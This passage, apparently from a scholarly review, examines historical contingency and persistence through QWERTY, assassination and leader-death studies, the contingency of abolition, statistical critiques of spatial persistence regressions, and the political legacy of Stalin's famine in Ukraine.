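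Showing that another design would have been better is much harder. David calls light-water reactors "sub"-optimal, but only in passing and without figures. In a later theoretical paper, Cowan showed why such comparisons are difficult. Each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is, so neglected options remain undeveloped and poorly understood. A planner might avoid this by testing several designs for longer before settling on one. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can confirm or refute a claim about what an abandoned technology would have become.

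### Chance and loss

Arthur's own examples show that whether early chance decided an outcome is a separate question from whether the outcome is worse than the alternative. In the example with two kinds of user, chance determines which technology wins, but neither is better overall, because the two groups are equally large and have equally strong preferences. In the payoff table, B would be better for a large population, but identical users will choose A in whatever order they arrive, so chance plays no part.

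The two claims also need different evidence. To support the first, historians need to show that at some point more than one outcome could have lasted, and that something other than lasting merit decided between them. To support the second, they need to estimate how well the losing option would have performed after the same years of use and improvement. There is good evidence that conditions in the 1870s and 1880s shaped today's QWERTY keyboard, weaker evidence that chance did, and very little evidence that QWERTY slowed typists by more than a few percent.

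## When small events change the path: assassinations and the abolition of slavery

Nobody can rerun the 1880s to see how often QWERTY would win, so the role of chance in its success remains a matter of judgement. Attempts to kill political leaders come closer to a rerun, because there have been hundreds of them and small accidents often decide whether the leader dies. On 8 November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the platform where he had been speaking. Comparing many such cases gives a measure of *contingency*, or how easily an outcome could have been different.

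### Killed or narrowly missed

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They compared the successful attempts with the failed ones. Assassins tend to strike in troubled countries, so a comparison with countries that had no attempts would confuse the effects of a killing with the effects of the existing trouble. Jones and Olken assumed that once an attacker has fired the gun or set off the bomb, whether the leader dies is close to chance. Countries in the two groups looked much alike before the attempt, which supports this assumption.

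Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after a successful assassination attempt than after a failed one, and there were some signs of this difference ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions, presumably because elections and rules of succession don't depend on any one person. The evidence on war is weaker, but a leader's assassination seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps ended large ones sooner.

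The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts, and part of it may come from the failures, since a leader who survives may crack down. Suppose, using invented figures that keep the 13-point gap, that an autocracy has a 5 percent chance of becoming a democracy if nobody attacks its leader, 3 percent after a failed attempt and 16 percent after a successful one. The killing itself then adds only 11 points compared with no attempt. Since about four in five attempts fail, an attempt would on average raise the chance of democracy by only about half a point. Assassination can therefore be a poor way to bring about democracy even when a leader's death matters a great deal.

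The effects also depend on who dies. *The Impact of Political Assassinations on Turnout* applies the same method to Colombia, using data on nearly 2,000 killings of local politicians between 1980 and 2023. Voter turnout was lower in municipalities where a politician died than in those where attempts failed, and the difference persisted in various elections even after a peace agreement.

### Leaders who died in office

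In an earlier paper, *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. There were 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, and 57 had enough economic data around them to study. Heart disease was the most common cause. Economic growth did not predict when leaders would die, so changes in growth are unlikely to have caused the changes of leader.

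For each death, they compared average growth in output per head in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. In Mozambique, output per head shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards. But across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost zero. This is expected even if leaders matter, since a successor may be better or worse. The test is therefore whether growth changed more than usual, in either direction.

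The changes in average growth between leaders had a variance 31 percent higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages should have a variance of 2 × 36 / 5, or 14.4. The excess is 31 percent of that, about 4.5. The old and new leaders each contribute half of the excess, about 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore add about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. That is a large effect, but by the same arithmetic, differences between leaders account for only about a quarter of the variance in these changes.

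The table groups the leaders by type of government. A variance ratio of 1 means no effect, and the p-values come from a test that ranks each change against changes in the same country at other times.

| Leaders who died | Deaths | Variance ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 0.017 |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 0.040 |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 0.106 |
| Autocrats without political parties | 9 | Not reported | 0.001 |
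| Autocrats with political parties | 15 | Not reported | 0.602 |

The pattern fits the assassination study, since individuals seem to matter most where institutions constrain them least. But some of the groups are tiny, and the result for all leaders weakens when the comparison leaves out the first two years after the death. The p-value then rises to 0.17, although for autocrats it stays close to 0.05.

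Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a test that does not depend on leaders' deaths. They measured how closely changes in growth coincided with changes of leader, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times while keeping the length of each one's rule. The real order fitted growth better than the shuffled ones did, and the difference was larger in autocracies. This test uses far more data than one based on deaths, but it does less to rule out the possibility that a bad economy drives leaders out.

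The contrast between autocracies and democracies is disputed. According to Berry and Fowler, William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that differences between leaders contribute at least as much to growth in democracies as in autocracies, and that growth in autocracies is more erratic for other reasons. Easterly and Pennings (2020) also found in *Leader Value Added* that few individual leaders made a statistically significant contribution to growth. So there is good evidence that leaders matter on average, but it is usually impossible to tell which ones did.

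### One killing in Sarajevo

The same difficulty arises with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in June 1914. Harris (2019), in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, reviews what historians have written about it. The killing itself could very easily have failed. One conspirator threw a bomb that missed the archduke's car, others did nothing, and Gavrilo Princip got his chance later that day only because of a mix-up over the route.

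It is less certain that the First World War would then have been avoided. The historian Sean McMeekin suggests that it might have been, while others emphasise alliances, militarism and nationalism that had built up over decades. Harris observes that historians rarely address the counterfactual directly and tend to write more vaguely about "causes". Even if the killing was necessary for a war in 1914, another crisis could have started a similar war in 1916 or 1920.

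Much also depended on the response. *Assassination and the Making of the Modern World* (Ware, 2026) reviews a history by Simon Ball, who argues that earlier assassinations had mostly failed to change the world because the countries attacked had reacted calmly. Vienna instead used the murder to build a case for war with Serbia. Ball also finds that most assassins failed to achieve great change or were disappointed by what followed. This is consistent with the comparison of hits and misses, because a killing can alter a country's path without taking it where the killer wanted. Princip, for example, had wanted greater Yugoslav autonomy from Austria-Hungary, but a world war followed.

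### The case that abolition was contingent

The abolition of slavery offers no near-misses to count. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to end the British slave trade. Within a few years it had inspired petitions from across the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and the Royal Navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trade.

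Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British abolition movement depended on the American Revolution. Many Britons had long thought slavery wrong without doing anything about it. When the colonies rebelled, Americans blamed slavery on British slave merchants and the British blamed it on American planters, which turned private unease into a political issue. The loss of America also made Britons more willing to consider moral reform of their empire. Quakers and Evangelicals each found that the cause served their other purposes, such as strengthening a religious identity.

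In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on this history to ask whether abolition was more like electricity, which societies were more or less bound to adopt once they knew of it, or like the necktie, a custom that spread almost everywhere but could easily have been something else. He thinks abolition might never have happened without the campaigners. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that MacAskill stresses that the activists could have chosen differently, while Brown stresses that the moment that made people listen to them might not have come.

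In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he believes that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He says that no country abolished it independently of British example or force. After 1815, British diplomatic and military pressure pushed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to give up their slave trades, and he doubts that those countries would have produced abolition movements on their own.

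### The case that it was coming anyway

The oldest alternative explanation is economic decline. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. This finding also fits the American South, where much of the wealth was still in enslaved people when the Civil War began. High profits gave slaveholders a reason to resist abolition, but economic change could still have helped defeat them, for instance by giving political power to manufacturers and workers who owned no slaves.

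Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. The uprising that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 destroyed slavery in the richest slave colony in the Americas and led to Haiti's independence, without help from the London campaigners. The uprising is the clearest exception to Brown's claim about British influence. Yet enslaved people had rebelled and escaped for as long as slavery had existed, so resistance alone does not explain why abolition came when it did. Brown stresses how unusual the circumstances in Saint-Domingue were in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity.

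A third possibility is that moral attitudes were changing across the Atlantic world. Slaveholders had long justified slavery as a merciful alternative to killing captives taken in a just war, but by the middle of the eighteenth century people were beginning to ridicule that argument. People also began to think more highly of strong feeling, including horror at suffering. Brown says he is less sceptical about the importance of these changes now than when he wrote his book. If attitudes were already changing in several countries, another campaign might have succeeded had the British one failed.

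### What other countries can tell

If slavery was bound to end, movements against it should have appeared independently in different places. Some places acted before Britain. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and Massachusetts courts ended slavery there in the early 1780s. Denmark passed a law in 1792 to end its Atlantic slave trade from 1803. These cases weaken the claim that abolition depended entirely on a few people in London.

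But these abolitions were not independent. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic shared books and arguments, the American states acted during or just after the revolution that Brown considers decisive, and the Danes expected Britain to abolish its slave trade soon. Later abolitions, such as Brazil's in 1888, came after decades of British pressure. Dozens of countries abolished slavery, but in one connected wave, so they count as only a few separate cases, like neighbouring villages in a persistence study.

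Abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted there until 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in industrial economies, so modern industry does not by itself rule out forced labour on a vast scale. Neither system lasted long in that form, though it took a world war to end the German one.

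Brown accepts that the question can't be settled, though he thinks abolition was "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth century. There is much better evidence for the more limited claim that the date and form of abolition could easily have been different. Brown thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, the movement's most important organiser, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

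### How long a contingent change lasts

Whether abolition would have come anyway is closely connected to how soon it would have come. Suppose the British campaign had failed, and that in every later year there was the same small chance that another movement would end slavery for good. The table shows the probability that slavery would have ended this way by each of three dates.

| Chance of abolition each year | By 1887 | By 1987 | By 2287 |
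|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

If the British campaign made abolition certain, its effect at each date is 100 percent minus the figure shown. If the yearly chance of abolition without the campaign was 2 percent, the effect is only 2 points by 1987. If the chance was 0.1 percent, the effect is still 82 points in 1987 and 61 points three centuries later. The effect fades in every row, even though the campaign itself was contingent.

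The chance of success was probably below 0.1 percent a year for most of history before 1787. Brown knows of no earlier movement that aimed to abolish slavery itself, as opposed to particular practices or the enslavement of particular peoples, and at 0.1 percent a year there would have been only about a 5 percent probability of 3,000 years passing without one. The counterfactual, however, depends on the chance after 1787, in a world with more printing, more wealth and more elected governments. People who think abolition was inevitable believe these changes raised the chance enormously, and Brown believes they raised it much less. Because there was only one wave of abolition, we cannot settle this disagreement by averaging over many cases, as we can with the 298 assassination attempts.

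The same reasoning applies to the assassination of an autocrat. Some autocracies whose leaders survived will become democracies later, which narrows the gap between them and the countries whose leaders were killed, even if none of the early democracies fails. The two groups may continue to differ in details such as who holds office and which laws pass, as in the chaotic model, while the chance of living in a democracy becomes similar in both. An effect that fades can still matter greatly to people alive in the meantime. If abolition had come to the British Caribbean fifty years later, about two more generations would have lived in slavery.

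## How much of the evidence survives stricter statistical tests

Neighbouring places in a persistence study are not independent cases, just as the countries that abolished slavery were not. Morgan Kelly centred a critique on this problem in a 2019 paper covering 27 studies. Kelly's next paper, *Understanding Persistence*, added basic checks for geographic trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by over half. A later version of the 2019 paper, written with Timothy Conley and published in a journal in 2025, covers 30 studies and takes this critique furthest.

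### Two unrelated maps

Conley and Kelly compared pairs of unrelated maps of 250 imaginary towns and got a false positive in 38 percent of runs. Some of these were very strong, with a t-statistic above 3 in 21 percent of all runs and above 4 in 8 percent. To keep false positives to 5 percent, a researcher would have to require a t-statistic of 4.4 instead of about 2.

In the simulation, t-statistics as large as 5 arise without any selective reporting. Values that large had seemed to be the literature's best defense against the charge of selective reporting, because a researcher who tries many variables might push a t-statistic just past 2, but hardly to 5. Clustering makes the variance of the average across the towns about 20 times what it would be if the towns were independent, so 250 towns give only about as much information about that average as 12 independent towns would.

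Many researchers correct their standard errors for similarity between neighbouring places, often with a method Conley published in 1999. In the simulation, this correction reduced false positives, but there were still too many when the clustering was strong. Dividing the map into 36 blocks and treating each as independent did no better, because adjacent blocks were still alike.

### From trend controls to large blocks

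Conley and Kelly took one leading regression from each of the 30 studies, with its full set of controls, and first added simple geographic trends. They used world region and distance from the equator for worldwide studies, and a curved surface in latitude and longitude for smaller areas. Ten results lost significance before they changed how the standard errors were calculated.

Conley and Kelly then ran a placebo test, in which they replaced the historical variable with random maps that had the same degree of clustering and counted how often a random map did at least as well as the real one. In the research on Jesuit missions in South America, the original regression linked literacy to distance from a mission with a p-value of 0.024, but 52 percent of the random maps gave a result at least as strong. Latitude and longitude account for 96 percent of the variation in distance from a mission,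 so nearly any smooth trend in literacy would look like an effect of the missions. The test leaves out separate evidence from the contrast with Franciscan missions, which had no such lasting effect.

Conley and Kelly also used the random maps to check the standard errors in the 24 studies where this was possible. If the standard errors are correct, about 5 percent of the maps should appear significant. The share was below 10 percent in only three studies, and it was 59 percent in the missions study.

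The synthetic outcome test instead keeps the real historical variable and replaces the modern outcome with a simulated one, made of a geographic trend plus clustered noise. For 14 of the 30 original regressions, Conley and Kelly could not rule out at the 5 percent level that the real outcome was also just a trend plus noise of this kind.

Their final procedure changes both the controls and the standard errors. It replaces the simple trends with a flexible surface over the map, detailed enough to follow the main geographic pattern in the outcome. It then divides the map into a few large blocks, usually four. Most places in a large block are far from the other blocks, so the block averages are nearly independent. But four blocks give little information about how uncertain the estimate is, so the t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant.

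The table counts the significant results at each stage, using Conley and Kelly's p-values. Rounding leaves two of the counts uncertain by one.

| Version of the 30 regressions | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|
| As published | 29 |
| Simple trends added | 20 |
| Flexible location controls, no correction for clustering | 17 or 18 |
| Same regressions, compared with synthetic outcomes | 10 or 11 |
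| Flexible location controls, large blocks | 2 |
| Same regressions, compared with synthetic outcomes | 1 |

One of the two surviving studies links the Spanish Inquisition to present-day income, and the other links trust to folktales in which tricksters are punished. Two more studies, including the one on medieval pogroms, have p-values below 0.10.

Two out of 30 is about what chance would produce if none of the effects existed. Conley and Kelly say that history's legacy may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand"; they do not conclude that the effects are absent. They also stress that they tested one regression per study and did not set out to disprove any study.

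The p-values give some support to this caution. If none of the effects existed, about 15 of the 30 p-values from the large-block method should be above 0.5, but only five are. Many of the effects may be real but measured too imprecisely to pass individually. Selection could also explain the low count. Journals accepted these papers because their original results were strong, and a result that was strong by luck will often stay fairly strong after an adjustment.

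### What the stricter tests can miss

The drop from 17 or 18 significant results to 2 comes entirely from the large blocks. An effect that an ordinary test would detect 80 percent of the time would pass a four-block test only about 48 percent of the time, even with the same underlying precision. This loss of power cannot explain the whole result, because if all 30 effects were real and of that size, about 14 should still have passed.

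The comparison with synthetic outcomes accounts for clustering without relying on the blocks, and about ten results pass it. These ten depend more heavily on the simulated noise resembling real noise, so Conley and Kelly prefer the blocks. Together, the two tests suggest that between two and ten of the 30 results are clearly distinguishable from geographic noise.

For some famous studies, the blocks make no difference. Conley and Kelly found that ordinary standard errors were adequate in six cases once the location controls were included, and none of the six results was significant even then. The six include the studies of settler mortality, the reversal of fortune, the plough, and slave exports and income. All of these compare whole countries, and adding the location controls is enough to make their results insignificant.

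Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that counties in nineteenth-century Prussia with more Protestants had higher literacy. Here, by contrast, the flexible controls reduce the estimated effect by only about a sixth, but the p-value still rises to 0.12 with large blocks.

Location controls can also hide a real effect, as they may have done for settler mortality. If location accounts for a share R² of the variation in the historical cause, controlling for it multiplies the standard error of the estimate by

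1 / √(1 − R²)

when nothing else changes. For the Jesuit missions, where R² is 0.96, the factor is 5, so a real effect with a t-statistic of 10 would fall to 2. In practice the controls also remove some noise from the outcome, which makes up part of the loss.

### Voth's reply and newer methods

In the survey *Persistence*, Voth objected that the 2019 version of Kelly's paper tested the first and simplest regression in each study. In the Prussian study, random maps outperformed the simplest regression 56 percent of the time, but outperformed the full version, which compares counties within the same district, only 1 percent of the time. Voth also complained that Kelly had picked the pogrom study's most fragile outcome, the Nazi vote in 1928.

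The first objection was a good one, but Conley and Kelly have since answered it by using regressions with full controls. The second objection stands because, for the pogroms, they still test only the 1928 vote.

Voth also argued that Conley's standard correction was sufficient, but later research contradicts this. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that unrelated variables can appear significantly linked, even with clustered or spatially corrected standard errors, if the similarity between places fades slowly enough with distance. Voth now accepts this point. *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth 2025), a practical guide to Müller and Watson's methods, states that the usual corrections fail when spatial dependence is too strong.

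Müller and Watson's preferred remedy is to subtract from each place's values a weighted average of the values in the places around it, with the nearest counting most. This largely removes smooth trends across the map, so the regression tests whether a town that differs from its surroundings in the past variable also differs from them in the outcome.

Becker and colleagues demonstrated this method with modern American data on how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. They say that significant results rarely become insignificant, but by the intervals in their table, 22 of 26 local characteristics were significantly related to mobility before the transformation, and 14 of those remained so afterwards. A much larger share survived than in the persistence studies under large blocks, but both the data and the method differ. Becker and colleagues planned to apply their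 method to several influential studies next.

Other methods do not require dividing the map into a few blocks. Müller and Watson (2021), in *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference*, base confidence intervals on a worst-case pattern of resemblance between places. The intervals are reliable in large samples when the actual resemblance is weak. Gupta (2026), in *Recent developments in spatial econometrics*, describes a 2025 method by DellaVigna and colleagues that measures dependence without relying on distance alone. This could help persistence studies, since two distant former colonies of the same empire may resemble each other more than either resembles its neighbours. Gupta observes that such methods spread gradually into applied economics.

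### Designs that depend less on the map

The critique is strongest when a study compares historical and modern conditions that both vary gradually across a map. It matters much less for comparisons of successful and failed assassinations, because chance determined which attempts succeeded, and the attempts took place in many countries over more than a century. Matching each town with a close neighbour, as Voigtländer and Voth did for the pogroms, also removes most broad geographic trends.

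A single old border provides limited evidence of persistence, because anything else that differs between its two sides can look like an effect of the border. The American portage towns provide stronger evidence in this respect because they lie on many separate rivers.

Studies of migrants have the advantage that people from different places end up living side by side. Sevilla's review, *Persistence*, points out that this removes spatial clustering to the extent that people mix. It removes clustering only in where they live now. Thousands of immigrants' children may trace their families to only a few dozen countries, and neighbouring countries of origin still resemble each other.

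### Many hypotheses and missing centuries

Even if researchers corrected perfectly for geography, they could still test many hypotheses and report only the ones that succeed. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before looking at the data. That would help, but with public historical data it is hard to prove that they hadn't already looked.

Sevilla calculated how many hypotheses researchers would have had to test before a correction for multiple testing made each result insignificant. The number was 7 for the pogroms, 8 for slave exports and income, and 57 million for mistrust in Africa, which is far more than anyone would test. But the last figure depends on the original standard error being correct, because a correction for multiple testing doesn't fix standard errors that are too small. The mistrust result disappears under Conley and Kelly's fuller controls for location.

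Selective publication makes effects look larger as well as more common. Suppose the true standardised effect and the standard error are both 0.10. An estimate has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so if journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least about twice the true effect. Based on a guess at the true effects, Sevilla estimates that designs like the slave-export study would exaggerate them by a factor of about 3 on average, and designs like the plough study by about 9.

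Arroyo Abad and Maurer also criticise studies that overlook institutional change between cause and outcome, which they call "anti-persistence". Skipping that period can also hide the real mechanism. Voth's example is Kaliningrad, formerly the German city of Königsberg. Michael Fritsch and co-authors found that self-employment rates within each industry around the city were similar in 1925 and 2010, even though the Germans had fled or been expelled and Soviet citizens had replaced them. They suggested that the newcomers had learned of the area's potential for small business and passed this knowledge down through the Soviet decades. Voth thinks surviving factories and infrastructure are a likelier explanation. In the study's own regressions, the 1925 self-employment rates are no longer statistically significant once the industries present that year are controlled for.

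### What an instrument measures

Instrumental variables can give a misleading size for an effect even when they establish that it exists. Bisin and Moro (2020), in *LATE for History*, point out that an instrument measures the effect only in places whose history it changed. Suppose better institutions would double income in four countries and raise it by 20 percent in six others, for an average gain of 52 percent. If low settler mortality led only the first four to adopt better institutions, the estimate would be 100 percent, which is correct for those four but nearly twice the average. Bisin and Moro think such differences are likely in persistence studies, because broad concepts like "institutions" or "culture" cover many mechanisms.

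An estimate can also be too large because early differences in institutions have partly faded. Suppose low mortality once improved a country's protection of property by 4 points, and only 2 points remain today. Some of the country's present income comes from the earlier, larger advantage, but the usual method attributes all of it to the remaining 2 points. Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp's correction for this problem, which Voth discusses, reduces the main settler mortality estimate by 45 percent. That would lower the slope from 0.94 to about 0.52, the same as in the ordinary regression without an instrument. For the Prussian literacy study, the reduction is only 9 percent.

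### Pooled effects

Sevilla averaged the results of the seven papers in the review, separately for correlations and for natural experiments. In the correlations, a one-standard-deviation increase in the historical cause goes with a change of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome, up or down (standard error 0.13). In the natural experiments, the change is 0.11 standard deviations (0.02). If both figures were simple correlation coefficients, the historical cause would account for about 8 percent of the variation in the outcome in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

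Sevilla calls the pooling "very naive", and there are reasons to agree. The papers study unrelated causes and outcomes, and Sevilla deliberately chose the result from each that best withstood criticism. The averages also leave out whether each effect was positive or negative, so pure noise would produce a pooled effect above zero.

The causal average looks precise mainly because two of its five estimates have small standard errors, which give them about 99 percent of the total weight. One is the effect of the slave trade on trust, which depends on respondents from three countries. The other concerns Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales had argued that self-government left these cities with a stronger civic culture, but Sevilla did not find their main outcomes robust. The estimate in the average is Sevilla's own, and its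 outcome is whether a city received a gold medal for resisting the fascists in 1943–45.

The averages of 0.28 and 0.11 come from different sets of papers, so the gap between them does not mean that three fifths of a typical correlation is spurious. Within single papers, switching to a natural experiment can raise or lower the estimate. The estimate roughly halves for trust in Africa and more than doubles for the plough, but the plough's standard error is so large that the higher figure means little.

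## Why some effects last and others fade

An event can affect people born centuries later only if something passes its effects on. In the cases so far, the link has mostly been rules and property, family teaching, physical structures, or people's expectations of one another. These channels often work together, but they last or fail for different reasons.

### What keeps an effect going

Rules and property rights last because the people who profit from them can use the profits to defend them. They do not depend on anyone's upbringing, so a government can end them quickly, as the United States did when it abolished slavery. Their effects may fade more slowly. If Dell is right about Peru, the labour draft left the conscripted districts with insecure land titles and few roads long after it ended in 1812.

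Local institutions can also outlive the trade that produced them. Sevilla's *Persistence* reviews a 2013 study in which Jha argued that Hindus and Muslims in South Asia's medieval ports depended on each other for business and built institutions that kept the peace. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns had less violence between the two groups, with a standardised effect of −0.17 (standard error 0.04). Using natural harbours as an instrument gives almost the same estimate, −0.16, but the standard error is 0.34, so it is unclear whether the ports caused the difference.

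A belief that lasts for centuries is almost certainly taught by neighbours, schools or churches as well as by parents. Voth's *Persistence* cites a German study by Dohmen and co-authors that compared parents' attitudes to risk and trust with those of their children, who were 25 on average. The parents' attitudes accounted for only 7 to 11 percent of the variation among the children. If parents were the only influence, roughly a quarter to a half of a difference between two groups would survive each generation, and at most about 3 percent would be left after five. Survey answers are noisy, so parents probably pass on more than this suggests, but about nine tenths would have to survive each generation to explain the result of the pogrom study. The need for teaching outside the family would explain why the link with medieval pogroms was missing in towns that grew quickly. Slow migration may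 weaken persistence less, because newcomers have time to learn local attitudes.

Roads and buildings outlast the people who made them, and repairing them usually costs less than starting again elsewhere. They can survive a complete change of population, as Kaliningrad's factories probably did. In Poland, the quality of nineteenth-century infrastructure still predicts infrastructure and prosperity today, according to research by Grosfeld and Zhuravskaya that Voth cites. New technology can make such structures useless, as happened to many canals when railways arrived.

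Effects sustained by expectations can last without teaching or enforcement, because each person who moves to a town or learns a keyboard layout gives the next person more reason to do the same. Such an effect can even grow, as the lead of American portage towns did after boat traffic stopped. It fades when people stop expecting others to stay, as happened in the towns of Roman Britain. Mistrust in Africa may partly work this way. Poverty tends to make people less trusting, and mistrust tends to keep them poor, so a region could stay poor and mistrustful even if parents never taught their children to distrust strangers. Evidence from people who moved away suggests this is only part of the explanation.

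| Case | Main likely channel | Time span | Direction of the effect | Did researchers observe fading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mine labour in Peru | Land rights, roads | 1812 to 2000s | Poorer | Disputed: growing recently, or gone before 1812 |
| Sugar factories in Java | Infrastructure, clusters of firms | 1830s to today | Richer | Not established |
| Slave trades and trust | Family and community | 1400–1900 to 2005 | Less trust | Trust measured only once |
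| Black Death pogroms | Community teaching | 1349 to 1920s | More hostility | Unclear: weak link in 1819, stronger later |
| Chinese elite families | Family skills and ties | About 1950 to today | Higher income | Vanished for a generation, then returned |
| East German attitudes | Upbringing and experience | 1990 to 2002 | More support for the state | Yes |
| American portage towns | Expectations | 1800s to 2000 | Denser population | No, the lead grew |

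### Comparing like with like

Voth distinguishes "apples-on-apples" studies, which measure much the same thing at both dates, from "apples-and-oranges" studies, which link different things. The pogrom study is apples-on-apples because it compares violence against Jews in 1349 and in the 1920s. A study that linked medieval pogroms to economic growth would be apples-and-oranges.

Like-with-like studies are easier to interpret because the proposed mechanism is simple: people kept an attitude or habit and passed it on. A link between pogroms and growth would need several further steps, each of which could have other causes. Researchers also have less freedom to search for a result. With 20 historical variables and 20 modern outcomes, they could test 400 pairs and find about 20 significant by chance, but only a few of the 400 would measure the same thing in both periods. As an example of a link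 that explains little, Voth cites a study of 30 European countries that connected Protestantism with the use of antimicrobial drugs. Protestant countries differ from Catholic ones in many other ways that could account for the correlation. When the two variables measure different things, an established theory, such as Boserup's on the plough, can help by limiting the pairs researchers would think of testing.

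Finding the same trait in a place at two different times does not prove that people passed it on directly. Chen, Kung and Ma found that the parts of China where more people passed the highest imperial examinations have more schooling today. Parents there may have taught their children to value education, but successful candidates also brought schools and political connections to their home districts. The pogrom study has a similar problem, since a weak town council could lead to a pogrom even where hostility to Jews was no greater than elsewhere.

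### How fast effects fade

Sevilla's *Persistence* finds no obvious relation between the size of the effect and the time span in seven studies. When the time span is measured between the midpoints of the periods, the correlation is about +0.2, but with only seven studies the true figure could lie anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.8. The studies also concern very different outcomes. Sevilla also finds no clear relation between the size of the effect and how long the original cause lasted.

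Most persistence studies measure a gap at only two dates, so they cannot show how it changed in between. Suppose a gap was 100 in 1500 and 20 in 2000. It may have shrunk by a constant percentage each year, to about 45 in 1750. It may have dropped to 20 within a century and stayed there. Or it may have reversed to −30 by 1750 and then reversed again.

A third date helps only if the measures are comparable. In Italy, Sevilla found that medieval self-government predicted resistance to the fascists in 1943–45 but not civic behaviour in the 2000s. The effect may have faded, but armed resistance and modern civic behaviour are so different that the contrast may also mean very little.

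*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) provides better evidence, measuring the persistence of women's work over two intervals. Countries that were 10 percentage points apart in women's labour force participation in 1970 were on average 3.3 points apart in 2012, after adjustments for income and other factors. If gaps always shrank at that rate, only about 4 percent would remain after 126 years. Yet women's role in pre-industrial farming, on a scale from 0 to 100, predicts participation in 2012 with a slope of 0.25, almost as steep as the 0.33 for participation in 1970. The comparison is rough because the scales and sets of countries differ, but it suggests that temporary fluctuations can make differences seem to fade quickly over a few decades while a more stable difference persists. According to Voth, income and status in families behave similarly, with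 grandchildren resembling their grandparents more than the link between parents and children would imply.

### Stalin's famine in Ukraine

The famine of 1932–34 killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine. Officials responded to a poor harvest by confiscating food from villages that had missed their grain quotas and stopping people from leaving to look for food. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) follows the political consequences in 386 districts over eight decades. It uses unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 as an instrument for famine deaths, since bad weather reduced harvests and so brought harsher punishment.

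In the table, a positive number means that districts with more famine deaths showed more opposition to Moscow.

| Period | Measure of opposition | Moscow's power to punish | Effect of doubling famine deaths, in standard deviations (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan bases | Mostly weak | +0.77 (0.09) |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only candidate | Strong | −0.45 (0.14) |
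| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 (0.15) |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | Weak | +0.36 (0.06) |
| 2009–13 | Protests under the pro-Russian president Yanukovych | Weak | +0.50 (0.17) |

Rozenas and Zhukov argue that the famine left people with both resentment and fear, and that people acted on the resentment only when Moscow seemed unable to punish them. A researcher who looked only at the 1950s would have concluded instead that the famine made people loyal.

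Voting and protesting are different acts, which could explain some of the change in direction. But the effect on partisan bases also reversed between 1943 and 1944, after the Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk. The timing is suggestive, though the Red Army's advance also changed where partisans had reason to camp. The protest results are less secure, because simple comparisons without the weather instrument give effects close to zero.

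A 2017 survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine provides separate support. In places that pro-Russian separatists had never held, people who had lost relatives in the famine were 0.38 points more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups than others were, on a five-point scale. In places that separatists had recently held for 90 days, the difference was −0.08, practically zero. Some respondents there may have hidden their views, as the theory predicts. Only about a fifth of respondents reported losing relatives, yet people in hard-hit areas were more anti-Russian whether or not their own family had suffered. Communities as well as families therefore seem to have kept the memory alive.

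Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* describes other effects that appeared only under certain political conditions. During the Greek debt crisis, sales of German cars fell most in areas where German troops had massacred civilians in the Second World War, although earlier sales there had shown no sign of hostility. Austrian towns that Ottoman armies had pillaged in 1529 and 1683 were no more right-wing than others until the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. In both countries, researchers could identify the trigger independently of the effect. The suggestion that German antisemitism lay dormant during the riots of 1819 lacks that kind of evidence.

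### When people keep a tradition

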